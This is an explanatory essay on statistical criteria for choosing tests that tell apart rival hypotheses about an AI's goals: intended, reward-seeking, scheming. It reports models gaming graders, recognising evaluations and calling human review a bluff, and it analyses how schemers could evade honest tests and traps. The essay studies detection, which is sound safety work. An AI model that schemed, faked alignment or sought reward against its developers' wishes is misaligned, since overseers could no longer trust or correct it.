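# Prior-Dependent and Prior-Free Criteria for Choosing Tests Between Rival Hypotheses About an AI's Goals

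## Choosing a test between rival explanations of an AI's behaviour

Optimal experimental design is the branch of statistics that studies how to choose which data to collect. It grew out of the agricultural trials of the early twentieth century. *Optimal experimental design*, a survey by Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), lists clinical trials, astronomy and nuclear physics among its present uses. One of the field's standing problems is how to choose tests when several hypotheses fit the existing data and the budget covers only some of the tests that could tell them apart. Some rules for choosing are prior-dependent, meaning that the experimenter must first say how probable each hypothesis is. Others are prior-free and need only the hypotheses and what each one predicts.

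AI safety researchers face the same problem when they try to find out what an AI system is trying to bring about. A developer who sees a system behave well wants to know why, because the reason affects what the system will do when conditions change. A goal hypothesis is a possible answer that is precise enough to predict the system's behaviour on a given test.

### Same behaviour, different goals

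An AI's good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what caused it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run right through the level instead, and a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. In levels where the coin lies to the right, a program that seeks the coin and one that simply runs right make the same moves, so an observer cannot distinguish them however many such levels they play.

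For language models, the troublesome stand-in for the developers' goals is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs in training. A model that does what its developers want and one that does what it thinks the grader rewards give the same answers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. A longer record of good answers in such cases therefore favours neither explanation.

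To separate them, Højmark and colleagues put the two authorities in conflict. They took a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model from capabilities training that included no safety training, and trained copies of it further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. In an early snapshot from the same run, the gap was much smaller, at 40% against 24%. These figures describe the retrained copies, not the original model. The team did not broadly compare the copies with the original on unrelated tasks, so a side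 effect of the retraining could account for part of the gap.

The experiment leaves open whether a model pleases the grader because it values the grader's approval or because approval serves some later purpose of its own. The follow-up post *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* reports that all of the team's results fit both accounts. It suggests telling them apart with a different intervention, changing what the model believes about whether graders have any power over its long-term goal and seeing whether its behaviour changes. So a test can be very good at separating one pair of hypotheses and useless for another, and its quality can only be judged for a specified pair.

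### Three goal hypotheses

Three hypotheses are enough to show the difficulty. Two are lightly simplified from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training.

An AI with the *intended* goal does what its developers instruct because they instruct it. Carlsmith's nearest category is the "training saint", which pursues what training rewards. The two are the same only if the developers rewarded what they meant to reward.

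A *reward-seeker* wants high reward in training for its own sake. Carlsmith limits this to reward on the current episode, meaning roughly the period over which training pushes the model to care about consequences. He compares it to an engineer who cares about good performance reviews and not about her widgets.

A *schemer* behaves well in training in order to pursue some later goal of its own. In the usual account, training would alter the goals of a model that performed badly, so the model performs well, keeps its goals, and waits until it can act on them safely. It is like an engineer who wants good reviews to get a raise and buy a nicer house.

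Højmark and colleagues use "reward-seeking" more broadly, for any model whose behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, which can include a schemer. The narrow sense is more useful for choosing tests, because reward-seekers in that sense and schemers respond differently to the same offer. Real systems may well be mixtures of the two, and there are also types in between, such as the "influence-seeker" in *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An influence-seeker wants to remain the AI that does the work after deployment and will give up reward to do so, but it need not have any plans beyond that.

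### Honest tests

A trap tests for misalignment by giving an AI a fake opportunity to misbehave unobserved, but a capable enough AI may see through the deception. An honest test avoids deception by credibly offering the AI high reward for openly doing something its developers do not want. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the AI gets good evidence that dishonest or harmful behaviour really will earn reward in a particular episode. In Redwood Research's version, developers give the AI full control over its own weights and training process inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

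A reward-seeker should accept. It may understand that the developers will then retrain it or decline to deploy it, but it does not care about consequences that come after the episode. An AI with the intended goal should refuse.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why a schemer is harder to identify by making it an offer. The tester knows what a reward-seeker wants and can offer it, but nobody knows what a particular schemer wants, so the offer may not interest it. Even if the offer is attractive, the schemer expects to gain more by staying hidden. In most cases, then, it refuses, as the intended AI does, and the refusal doesn't help the tester tell them apart. Carlsmith adds that a shrewd schemer might accept the offer to pass for a reward-seeker.

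Honest tests also fail if the AI does not believe them. An AI has little reason to trust its developers not to interrupt the episode as soon as it misbehaves and train the behaviour away. Redwood Research adds that if developers train directly against what an honest test reveals, the AI may learn to disbelieve honest tests.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a post about snapshots of o3, shows how hard it is to interpret such a test in practice. The prompt in this environment asks for one sort of number, while a stray hint suggests that another sort earns the reward. A late snapshot followed the hint more often than an early one. It still sometimes followed the hint after the researchers told it that doing so would be misaligned, and after they told it that a human would read its reasoning.

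One commenter saw this as a kind of honest test that had caught something close to a reward-seeker, since a schemer would be unlikely to give itself away in a toy environment. The post's author disagreed. In its reasoning, the model often wrote that nobody would catch it or that the developers secretly wanted the exploit, and it sometimes wrote that the threat of human review was a bluff. A schemer could also correctly judge that such a small offence would never lead to serious retraining. The author concluded of the model that "we can't tell what it is". The objection seems right as far as it goes. An honest test separates reward-seekers from schemers only if open misbehaviour would make the schemer lose something it cares about, and a toy environment may not meet that condition.

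### The running example

Suppose a tester has two tests, and on each run of either test the AI either misbehaves or does not. Test A is an honest test. Test B gives the AI an apparent chance to gain lasting influence, such as an unguarded way to keep a copy of itself running after the project ends. The table gives the probability that the AI misbehaves on a single run under each hypothesis.

| | Intended | Reward-seeker | Schemer |
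|---|---|---|---|
| Test A (honest test) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Test B (apparent chance of lasting influence) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The 0.1 entries allow for accidents and misunderstandings. A reward-seeker mostly ignores the bait in test B because lasting influence brings it no reward on the episode.

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic clear. The 0.9 for schemers on test B is the most generous, because test B is a trap and real schemers may be much harder to expose. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models recognised a reward-seeking evaluation as a test and gave the answer they thought would look best. In one, a model identified the stated grader preference as a trap and sided with the leadership.

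### From a result to a new belief

A *prior* is the set of probabilities the tester gives the hypotheses before seeing the results. A *likelihood* is the probability of a result if a given hypothesis is true, so the table above lists the likelihoods of "misbehaves". To apply Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood for the result that occurred, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities, called the posterior, sum to one.

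Take a tester who starts with one third on each hypothesis, runs test A once, and sees misbehaviour. The products are:

- intended: 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033
- reward-seeker: 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.300
- schemer: 1/3 × 0.1 = 0.033

The three products of prior and likelihood sum to 0.367. Dividing each by that total gives the reward-seeker hypothesis a probability of about 0.82 and each of the others about 0.09. If the AI had not misbehaved, the reward-seeker hypothesis would have fallen to about 0.05 and the other two would have risen to about 0.47 each.

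Test A leaves the odds between the intended and schemer hypotheses unchanged, whichever result comes up. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the hypotheses' likelihoods, which is 1 for either result. Whatever the prior, a thousand runs would leave the tester exactly as unsure between an obedient AI and a schemer as before the first run.

### How far apart two hypotheses are

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in one result. Before running a test, the tester needs to know how much evidence it will give on average, and the standard measure of that is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For two distributions P and Q over the possible results y,

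D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log₂ [P(y) / Q(y)]

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is measured in bits, and one bit of evidence doubles the odds. The divergence is the average number of bits by which a result favours P over Q when P is true. Huan and colleagues note that it is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

For test A, let P be the reward-seeker's distribution (0.9 misbehaves, 0.1 does not) and Q the intended AI's (0.1 misbehaves, 0.9 does not). A reward-seeker misbehaves nine times in ten, which multiplies the odds that it is a reward-seeker by 9, a gain of log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. One time in ten it does not misbehave, which divides those odds by 9, a loss of 3.17 bits. The average gain is 0.9 × 3.17 − 0.1 × 3.17 = 2.54 bits per run.

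People often speak of KL divergence as a distance, but *KL-optimum designs* (2012), a paper on choosing experiments to discriminate between statistical models, points out that it is not symmetric. Compare an AI that misbehaves half the time with one that misbehaves nine times in ten. The divergence is 0.74 bits if the first is the truth and 0.53 if the second is. In the running example the two directions agree, because 0.1 and 0.9 mirror each other, and a single table will do:

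| Bits per run | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Intended and reward-seeker | 2.54 | 0 |
| Intended and schemer | 0 | 2.54 |
| Reward-seeker and schemer | 2.54 | 2.54 |

KL divergence also measures how much a schemer's caution would weaken test B. If a schemer took the bait only 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the intended AI, the divergence when the AI is the intended one would fall from 2.54 bits to about 0.05. The tester would then need nearly fifty runs to expect as much evidence as one run gives in the example.

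### Designs as shares of a budget

A tester who can afford several runs can divide them among different tests. A *design* is the choice of tests or, when the tests repeat, the share of runs each receives. Huan and colleagues trace the idea to work by Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1959. If n_i of the n runs go to test i, its share is n_i/n, and the shares sum to one. For example, seven runs of test A and three of test B make the design (0.7, 0.3).

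Statisticians usually let the shares of runs take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the best design easier to find, and call the result a continuous or approximate design. Because a test can only be run a whole number of times, *Efficient computation of Bayesian optimal discriminating designs* (2015), like most work in the field, includes a rounding step that converts the shares to whole numbers of runs.

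A design separates two hypotheses by the weighted average of the separations its tests achieve. The design (0.7, 0.3) separates intended from reward-seeker by 0.7 × 2.54 = 1.78 bits per run, and intended from schemer by only 0.76. Both tests separate reward-seeker from schemer equally well, so that separation is 2.54 bits however the tester divides the budget. The division affects only the other two pairs, and moving part of the budget from test B to test A increases the separation of one pair by exactly as much as it reduces that of the other.

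The likelihoods don't favour either side of that trade-off, but the tester's opinions might. Someone who considers schemers very improbable may think test B is a waste of money, while a colleague who fears schemers most may want to run little else. Researchers disagree about how probable each goal type is. Carlsmith's 2023 estimate for scheming, in a specified kind of advanced system, was about 25%. But the tester is running the tests because nobody knows which hypothesis is true. If a prior leads the tester to spend less on test B, it also leads them to spend less on the only evidence that could tell a schemer from an obedient AI. Should the choice between A and B depend on how probable the tester thinks each hypothesis is?

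## How the prior enters expected information gain

Under expected information gain (EIG), the most popular criterion in Bayesian experimental design, the choice between tests A and B should depend strongly on the prior. EIG is the average reduction in uncertainty about the hypotheses that a tester expects from a test. Lindley introduced it in 1956, drawing on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

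### Two ways to compute the same number

Shannon's measure of uncertainty is entropy. For hypotheses with probabilities p_i,

H(p) = −Σ p_i × log₂ p_i

Entropy is zero when one hypothesis has probability 1 and greatest when all are equally probable. Three equally probable hypotheses have an entropy of 1.58 bits.

Take a tester whose prior is 0.70 for the intended goal, 0.28 for the reward-seeker and 0.02 for the schemer. The entropy of this prior is 0.99 bits. To score test A, the tester works out what they would believe after each possible result. On this prior the AI misbehaves with probability 0.70 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.324. Misbehaviour would move the three probabilities to about 0.22, 0.78 and 0.01, with an entropy of 0.80 bits. Good behaviour would move them to 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03, with an entropy of 0.42 bits. Weighting each entropy by the probability of the result that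 leads to it, the tester expects 0.55 bits of uncertainty to remain. The EIG of test A is therefore 0.99 − 0.55 = 0.44 bits. In symbols,

EIG = H(prior) − Σ M(y) × H(posterior after y)

where M(y) is the probability the tester gives to result y before running the test. M is a mixture of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the prior: M(y) = Σ p_i × P_i(y).

The same number also comes out of a formula that never mentions entropy:

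EIG = Σ p_i × D(P_i‖M)

Expected information gain can be computed as the expected fall in entropy over the hypotheses, or as the average KL divergence of each hypothesis's predictions from the mixture of all their predictions, with the prior supplying the weights. The two are equal because, by Bayes' rule, the ratio of a hypothesis's posterior to its prior equals P_i(y)/M(y), where P_i(y) is the probability of result y under hypothesis i and M(y) is its probability under the mixture. The average logarithm of the first ratio is the expected fall in entropy, and the average logarithm of the second is the weighted divergence. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) call the first reading inferential, since it measures how much the result would tell the tester about the hypothesis, and the second predictive, since it measures how much knowing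 the hypothesis would help the tester predict the result.

### Where the prior acts

The divergence formula shows how each hypothesis contributes to each test's score.

| | Prior | Divergence from mixture, test A | Divergence from mixture, test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Reward-seeker | 0.28 | 1.05 | 0.002 |
| Schemer | 0.02 | 0.20 | 2.35 |
| **Weighted average (EIG, bits)** | | **0.44** | **0.05** |

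The prior enters most plainly as the outer weights. Test B separates the schemer from the mixture by 2.35 bits, the largest figure in the table, but the tester multiplies that figure by the schemer's prior probability, 0.02.

The prior also affects the mixture from which each divergence is measured. Two hypotheses that predict good behaviour on test B hold 98% of the prior, so the mixture is almost identical to their prediction and they contribute almost nothing to the expected information gain. The schemer's prediction is far from the mixture because the schemer has so little weight in it. If the schemer's prior rose to 0.28, the mixture would move towards its prediction and its divergence would drop from 2.35 bits to 1.05, but its contribution would still grow because of its heavier weight.

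Finally, the prior determines how much entropy there is to remove. A tester who assigns a 2% probability to the AI being a schemer has only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about it. A perfect test, one that caught every schemer and never raised a false alarm, could therefore score at most 0.14 bits. It would still rank below a single run of test A, even with A's accidents counted.

Swapping the last two priors, so that the schemer has 0.28 and the reward-seeker 0.02, also swaps the scores, even though the AI and the tests are the same. Test A now gets 0.05 bits and test B gets 0.44.

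### A rare hypothesis beside a dominant one

For an improbable hypothesis there is a simple approximation. Let P₁ be the predictions of a rare hypothesis with prior ε, and P₀ those of a dominant hypothesis with the rest of the prior. If the tester measures divergences from P₀ instead of from the mixture, the dominant hypothesis contributes zero and the rare one contributes ε × D(P₁‖P₀). That overstates the EIG by exactly the divergence of the mixture from P₀:

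EIG = ε × D(P₁‖P₀) − D(M‖P₀)

The mixture differs from P₀ by an amount proportional to ε, and the KL divergence between two nearly identical distributions shrinks with the square of their difference. For small ε, the subtracted term is therefore negligible, and the score is roughly the rare hypothesis's prior times its divergence from the dominant one.

On test B the intended AI and the reward-seeker behave alike, so they count as one dominant hypothesis with a prior of 0.98. The approximation gives 0.02 × 2.54 = 0.051 bits, and subtracting the 0.002 bits it omits gives the exact score of 0.049 bits. The approximation fails for hypotheses that are not rare: for the reward-seeker on test A, it gives 0.71 bits instead of 0.44.

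The expected information gain of a test for a rare hypothesis is thus nearly proportional to the prior probability the tester assigns to that hypothesis. A colleague who puts schemers at 0.2% instead of 2% would score test B at about 0.005 bits, a tenth as much. Estimates for unusual possibilities can easily differ by a factor of ten, and there are seldom past cases to show which is right.

### The score across all priors

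Test A's score depends only on the prior of the reward-seeker hypothesis, because the other two hypotheses predict the same behaviour on that test. Test B's score is the same function of the schemer hypothesis's prior, so one table covers both tests.

| Prior of the hypothesis the test singles out | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 0.28 | 0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0.21 |
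| 1 | 0 |

Expected information gain is zero for any test, however good, when the tester is certain of either hypothesis. If one hypothesis has probability 1, the mixture is the same as that hypothesis's prediction, so the divergence between them is zero and there is no entropy left to remove.

Between its ends the curve is concave, meaning that it bends downwards all the way. This follows from a third version of the formula, EIG = H(M) − Σ p_i × H(P_i), the entropy of the predicted result minus the average entropy that would remain if the tester knew the hypothesis. The average is linear in the prior. The entropy of the mixture is concave in the prior, because the mixture is linear in the prior and entropy is a concave function. Subtracting a linear function from a concave one leaves it concave. So the EIG under a blend of two priors is at least as high as the same blend of the two EIGs.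 For example, if one tester is sure that the AI has the intended goal and another is sure that it is a schemer, test B scores zero for each of them, but it scores 0.53 bits under a prior halfway between theirs.

*Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) uses two blood tests to show that a small shift in the prior can reverse their ranking. The sensitive test almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive for half of healthy patients. The balanced test has false positive and false negative rates of about 18.4% each. For a patient with a 50% chance of having the condition, both tests have an expected information gain of about 0.22 nats, or 0.31 bits.

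The sensitive test scores higher than the balanced one when the prior probability of illness is above 50%, and lower when it is below. The balanced test scores 0.20 bits at both 80% and 20%, while the sensitive test scores 0.27 at 80% and 0.17 at 20%. A negative result on the sensitive test nearly rules out the condition, which is most informative when the doctor expected the patient to be ill. If the doctor expected the patient to be healthy, the most likely surprise is a positive result, which is probably a false alarm. Go and Isaac use the example to motivate a version of EIG that guards against small errors in the prior.

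The prior affects how two tests rank only when they are good at different things. Other rankings hold under every prior, and Lindley used his measure to compare certain pairs of experiments in this way. The weakened version of test B, in which a schemer takes the bait only 20% of the time, has no higher expected information gain than the original under any prior, because a tester could imitate its results by randomly altering some of the original's.

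### Box and Hill's criterion

Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, applied expected information gain to choosing between several candidate mechanisms for one phenomenon. The scientist runs the experiment with the largest expected fall in the entropy of the models' probabilities, updates the probabilities, and repeats until one model passes a threshold such as 0.95. Hainy, Price and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Bayesian Design for Model Discrimination via Classification*, call this expected fall the mutual information between model and data, and describe it as the most popular Bayesian criterion for discriminating between models.

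For most continuous measurements the exact EIG involves a difficult integral, so Box and Hill maximised an upper bound on it. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, write the bound as a sum over pairs of hypotheses:

EIG ≤ Σ p_i × p_j × [D(P_i‖P_j) + D(P_j‖P_i)]

An upper bound on expected information gain replaces each hypothesis's divergence from the mixture with the weighted average of its divergences from the mixture's components, which is never smaller. In the running example, the bound is 1.02 bits for test A and 0.10 bits for test B. It ranks the tests correctly, but its value for test A exceeds the 0.99 bits of uncertainty the tester started with.

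Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the gain, since a lower bound would at least guarantee a minimum. They also noted that the upper bound can lead an experimenter to tests about hypotheses that earlier data have nearly ruled out, because KL divergence has no ceiling and can outweigh a tiny product p_i × p_j. If a schemer sometimes misbehaves on a test and no other AI ever does, one hypothesis gives zero probability to a result that another allows, so the bound is infinite for any schemer prior above zero. The true gain for the tester with a 2% prior is still at most 0.14 bits. In such cases the bound happens to counteract the low weight that exact EIG gives to rare hypotheses.

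With two hypotheses, the product of their probabilities is the same for every test, so Box and Hill's bound ranks the tests the same way whatever the prior. For Go and Isaac's blood tests, the bracketed sum is about 27 bits for the sensitive test and 2.7 bits for the balanced one. A doctor who used the bound would choose the sensitive test for every patient, including those for whom the balanced test has the higher exact score.

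Despite these oddities, the procedure usually needed about as many observations as one by the statistician Herman Chernoff, or fewer, when Meeter and colleagues simulated both. They attributed this to the procedure not committing too early to one line of testing. But every simulation started from equal prior probabilities, so we can infer little from the results about how the procedure would perform with a lopsided prior.

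### The trouble with updated model probabilities

*A new approach for sequential experimental design for model discrimination* (Schwaab, Silva and colleagues, 2006) describes how a scientist updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation, using likelihoods that depend on parameters fitted to the earlier data. In 1983 Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti objected to these probabilities, showing that because of this dependence, the same observations in a different order can lead to different probabilities.

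An invented example shows how. Model 1 predicts that measurements scatter around 0 with variance 1. Model 2 predicts the same variance around an unknown value, which the scientist estimates from the first measurement. The models start out equally probable, and the measurements are 0 and 2. If 0 comes first, model 2 predicts that the next measurement will be near 0, but with variance 2 because the estimate is uncertain. A measurement of 2 is then more probable under model 2 than under model 1, so model 2's probability rises to 66%. If 2 comes first, model 2 predicts that the next measurement will be near 2. It is 0, which is more probable under model 1, so model 2's probability falls to 21%.

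This objection does not apply to the running example, because each goal hypothesis has fixed likelihoods and their product is the same in any order. The objection would apply if the tester used early runs to estimate how often a schemer takes the bait and then scored the schemer hypothesis only on later runs.

Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti also pointed out that Box and Hill's formula can pick experiments where the models differ mainly in how uncertain their predictions are, rather than in what they predict. Their own criterion divides the squared difference between predictions by the combined variance, and uses no model probabilities. Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018) explain in *GPdoemd* that the scientist then discards any model that fits the data too poorly, even if that leaves none. Box and Hill's procedure ranks the models only against each other, so one of them always ranks first.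 A tester who has left the AI's real goal off the list would want to know that none of the candidates fits.

Schwaab and colleagues accepted the objection about order but kept the weighting. They calculate each model's probability afresh from its overall fit to the data, then multiply the separation between each pair of models by the product of their probabilities. An adjustable exponent on that product lets the scientist strengthen or weaken the weighting.

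### The case for letting the prior decide

Schwaab and colleagues think it reasonable to concentrate effort on the most probable models. To see why, suppose the tester's prior is accurate, so that among 1,000 AIs like this one, 700 have the intended goal, 280 are reward-seekers and 20 are schemers. If the tester ran test B once on each, about 116 would misbehave, and 98 of those would be non-schemers misbehaving by accident. For the other 884, the tester would go from thinking scheming improbable to thinking it very improbable. If the tester ran test A instead, about 324 would misbehave, and 252 of those would be reward-seekers. On average, a run of test A would change the tester's beliefs far more than a run of test B.

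There is also a formal argument for EIG, which Abdulsamad and colleagues trace to Bernardo's 1979 work. If a tester must state a probability for each hypothesis and is later scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true one, their best policy is to state what they believe. The EIG of a test then equals the improvement in score they should expect from running it. This assumes that the likelihoods are right. The expected improvement is also calculated with the tester's own prior, so it may not hold for a colleague with a different one.

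Other prior-dependent criteria can assign less value than EIG does to tests for rare hypotheses. Hainy and colleagues compare EIG with the misclassification rate, the probability that the tester's best guess after the test is wrong. Before any test, the tester in the example guesses "intended" and is wrong 30% of the time. Test A cuts this to about 12%. Test B leaves it at 30%, because no result of a single run would change the guess. Even an AI that takes the bait is more likely to have the intended goal (60%) than to be a schemer (16%). Test B therefore has no value by this criterion, but it has some EIG because its results can shift the tester's beliefs without changing the guess.

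Hainy and colleagues mention a remedy, penalizing some mistakes more than others. If the penalty for overlooking a schemer is more than about four times the penalty for any other mistake, a tester who sees the AI take the bait should treat it as a schemer, and test B becomes worth running. EIG doesn't include such penalties, so a bit of information about schemers counts the same as a bit about anything else.

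### Can the higher-scoring test be the worse one?

Jones and Meng (2019), in *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design*, object that EIG averages over results drawn from the mixture of hypotheses, although in most scientific problems only one hypothesis is true and no results come from a mixture. They grant that a Bayesian who treats the true hypothesis as uncertain is right to maximise EIG, but argue that scientists testing hypotheses are not asking a Bayesian question.

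For two hypotheses, Jones and Meng propose measuring how far a test is expected to lower one hypothesis's probability, relative to its prior, when the other is true. The value is the same whichever hypothesis is true, so the experimenter need not guess which one is. The measure still depends on the prior probabilities, and they leave extending it to more than two hypotheses for later work.

They compared it with Box and Hill's entropy criterion on 400 pulsating stars of two types. An initial classification misclassified 61 of them, and each method was then used to choose the times of up to 100 simulated follow-up observations per star. The new measure corrected the mistakes somewhat faster than the entropy criterion, which did better than random choice. Jones and Meng say more work is needed to establish whether their objection explains the gap. They gave both types equal probability when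 computing their measure, so the comparison does not show how it handles a hypothesis with low prior probability.

Their constructed counterexample does involve one. A common hypothesis has prior 0.999 and a rare one 0.001. Under the common hypothesis, a measurement falls between 0 and 1 with probability 0.1 and between 1 and 2 with probability 0.9, whichever design the experimenter uses. Under the rare hypothesis the two available designs behave differently:

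- In the *reversal* design, the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 change places.
- In the *smoking-gun* design, the measurement follows the common hypothesis 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time it falls between 3 and 4, which the common hypothesis rules out.

The reversal design separates the hypotheses by 2.54 bits, as test B does, and its EIG is about 0.0025 bits. The smoking-gun design's EIG is about 25 times lower, at about 0.0001 bits. But a single measurement from the reversal design can raise the probability of the rare hypothesis to 0.9% at most, so the experimenter will still believe the common one. The smoking-gun design reveals the rare hypothesis 1% of the time when it is true. Since both designs leave the experimenter believing the common hypothesis when that one is true, the smoking-gun design is never worse at reaching the right conclusion and sometimes better, despite its lower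 EIG.

Jones and Meng call the example somewhat contrived, and it depends on the experimenter stopping after one measurement. With the reversal design, each measurement between 0 and 1 multiplies the odds on the rare hypothesis by 9, and each one between 1 and 2 divides them by 9. Four more of the first kind than of the second are enough to outweigh prior odds of 999 to 1 against it. If the rare hypothesis is true, that takes about five measurements on average, while the smoking-gun design takes about a hundred to produce its decisive result. An experimenter who can keep measuring should therefore prefer the reversal design, which also has the higher EIG. But an experimenter who maximizes EIG will keep choosing it only if no other available test scores more than 0.0025 bits.

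## How a misallocated prior leaves hypotheses untested

Most testers of AI systems can do more than one run. Whether they test an improbable hypothesis then depends on how they plan the runs and when they stop. For example, the tester whose prior is 0.70 for the intended goal, 0.28 for the reward-seeker and 0.02 for the schemer might have ten runs to divide between tests A and B.

### Ten runs chosen in advance

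The simplest plan is to score each test once and give every run to the one with the highest score. Test A scores 0.44 bits and test B scores 0.05, so all ten runs in the budget go to test A. If the AI is a schemer, it will behave well on about nine of them. The tester will then nearly rule out the reward-seeker, but the odds between the intended goal and the schemer will still be the prior's 35 to 1, because no run tested the schemer hypothesis.

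This plan mistakenly counts the value of the first run ten times. A second run of test A partly repeats the first, so the tester should score the batch jointly, as the expected information gain of all its results together. The joint score of two runs is the score of the first plus the average score of the second, calculated with the beliefs the tester would hold after seeing the first result. Two runs of test A are therefore worth 0.63 bits, not 0.88.

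Successive runs of test A add about 0.44, 0.19, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03 bits. These gains have to shrink because test A only tests whether the AI is a reward-seeker, and the tester has only 0.86 bits of uncertainty about that. A first run of test B adds just under 0.05 bits no matter how many runs of test A come before it, so it is a better choice than a fifth run of test A.

| Budget | Best split under joint scoring | Joint EIG (bits) | EIG if every run goes to test A |
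|---|---|---|---|
| 4 runs | 4 A, 0 B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 runs | 4 A, 1 B | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| 10 runs | 6 A, 4 B | 0.95 | 0.85 |

A tester with ten runs who scores them jointly therefore gives four to test B, the test for schemers. The prior still determines how large the budget must be before test B gets any runs. A colleague who puts schemers at 0.2% and the intended goal at 71.8% would give it none until the budget reached nine runs.

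Joint scoring also takes more computation, because there are about 20 million ways to divide ten runs among twenty tests. A common shortcut is to build the batch one run at a time, always adding the test that raises the joint score most. In the example, this gives the same split of six and four.

### Choosing each run after seeing the last

A tester who can wait for each result does not need to choose the whole batch in advance. In adaptive testing, they run one test, update their beliefs, score both tests again and run whichever now scores higher.

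| Results so far | Intended | Reward-seeker | Schemer | EIG of test A | EIG of test B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.280 | 0.020 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| One good result on test A | 0.932 | 0.041 | 0.027 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Two good results on test A | 0.968 | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Two good results nearly rule out the reward-seeker. Test B ranks above test A once the reward-seeker is less probable than the schemer, so the third run uses test B.

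The prior delays this moment surprisingly little. The reward-seeker starts out 14 times as probable as the schemer, and each good result on test A divides that ratio by nine. The tester therefore needs the smallest number of good results n for which 9ⁿ exceeds 14, which is two. In general,

n ≈ log(prior of reward-seeker / prior of schemer) / log 9, rounded up

A tester who assigns schemers a prior of 0.2% needs three good results, and one who assigns them a prior of one in a million needs six. The delay grows only logarithmically as the prior shrinks. If the AI misbehaves by accident on test A, one more good result offsets it.

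If the AI is a schemer and takes the bait on the next three runs, the tester's probability that it is a schemer rises to 95%. A tester who began at 49 to 1 against scheming can reach the right answer in as few as five runs.

This reassuring result depends on strong tests, a short list of hypotheses, and a tester who keeps testing. If each good result divided the ratio by 1.5 instead of nine, the tester with the 2% prior would need seven of them before trying test B, and the one-in-a-million tester would need thirty-one. The delays also add up if ten other hypotheses are all more probable than the schemer and each needs its own test.

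### Stopping at 95% confidence

Testers often stop once one hypothesis's probability passes a threshold, as Box and Hill's procedure does. Suppose this tester stops at 95%. After one good result on test A, the intended hypothesis has a probability of 93%, so testing continues. After a second, its probability is 97%, and the tester stops one run before they would have used test B.

If the first run gives misbehaviour, test A still scores higher for the second run. One good and one bad result, in either order, return the tester to the prior. Two bad results in a row from there raise the probability of the reward-seeker hypothesis to 97%, and testing stops. So the procedure can end with "intended" or "reward-seeker", but it never runs test B on any AI.

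The procedure labels a schemer "intended" about 99% of the time, with a reported confidence of 97%, and "reward-seeker" the other 1%. The odds of intended against schemer are 35 to 1 at the end, as they were at the start. More runs of test A could not have raised the confidence above 0.70/0.72, or 97.2%, because the remaining 2.8% is the schemer's share of the combined prior for intended and schemer, which test A cannot reduce.

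The 97% figure is correct if the prior is accurate, because about 97% of the AIs labelled "intended" would then have the intended goal. But if, of 1,000 such AIs, 500 had the intended goal, 200 were reward-seekers and 300 were schemers, the tester would see similar results and still report 97%, though only 62% of the "intended" labels would be right. The tester's confidence that these AIs aren't schemers comes from the prior rather than the tests.

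A higher threshold does not reliably solve this problem. At 98%, this tester would have to run test B, because test A alone cannot raise their confidence that far. But the colleague with the 0.2% prior would pass 99% after two good results on test A alone.

Reporting how strongly the results favour one hypothesis over another would be more useful. After two good results on test A, the evidence favours the intended goal over the reward-seeker by 81 to 1, but the ratio between the intended goal and the schemer is 1 to 1. Neither ratio depends on the prior, and a reader who saw the second would know that nobody had tested for schemers.

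### Does the most informative test find the right answer?

The example's arithmetic assumes the tester knows what each hypothesis predicts. Psychologists have studied what happens when the predictions are less clear, because they use similar methods to infer how people think from what they do.

In *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) simulated players of a planning game. Each player clicks to uncover rewards on a branching tree and then picks a path through it. Some players planned one step ahead, others two or three, and the researchers wanted to find the size of tree that would best reveal how far ahead a player planned.

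The six-level tree had the highest expected information gain (EIG), at 0.52 against 0.50 for the five-level tree. But when the team inferred planning depth from sets of five recorded games, the five-level tree gave the right answer every time and the six-level tree only two times in three. This is weak evidence against EIG, because recovery rates in this comparison come only in thirds, and the gap seems to come from a single depth that one tree identified and the other missed. In the larger set of simulations used to compute the EIG scores, the six-level tree recovered the right depth slightly more often, at 72% against 69%.

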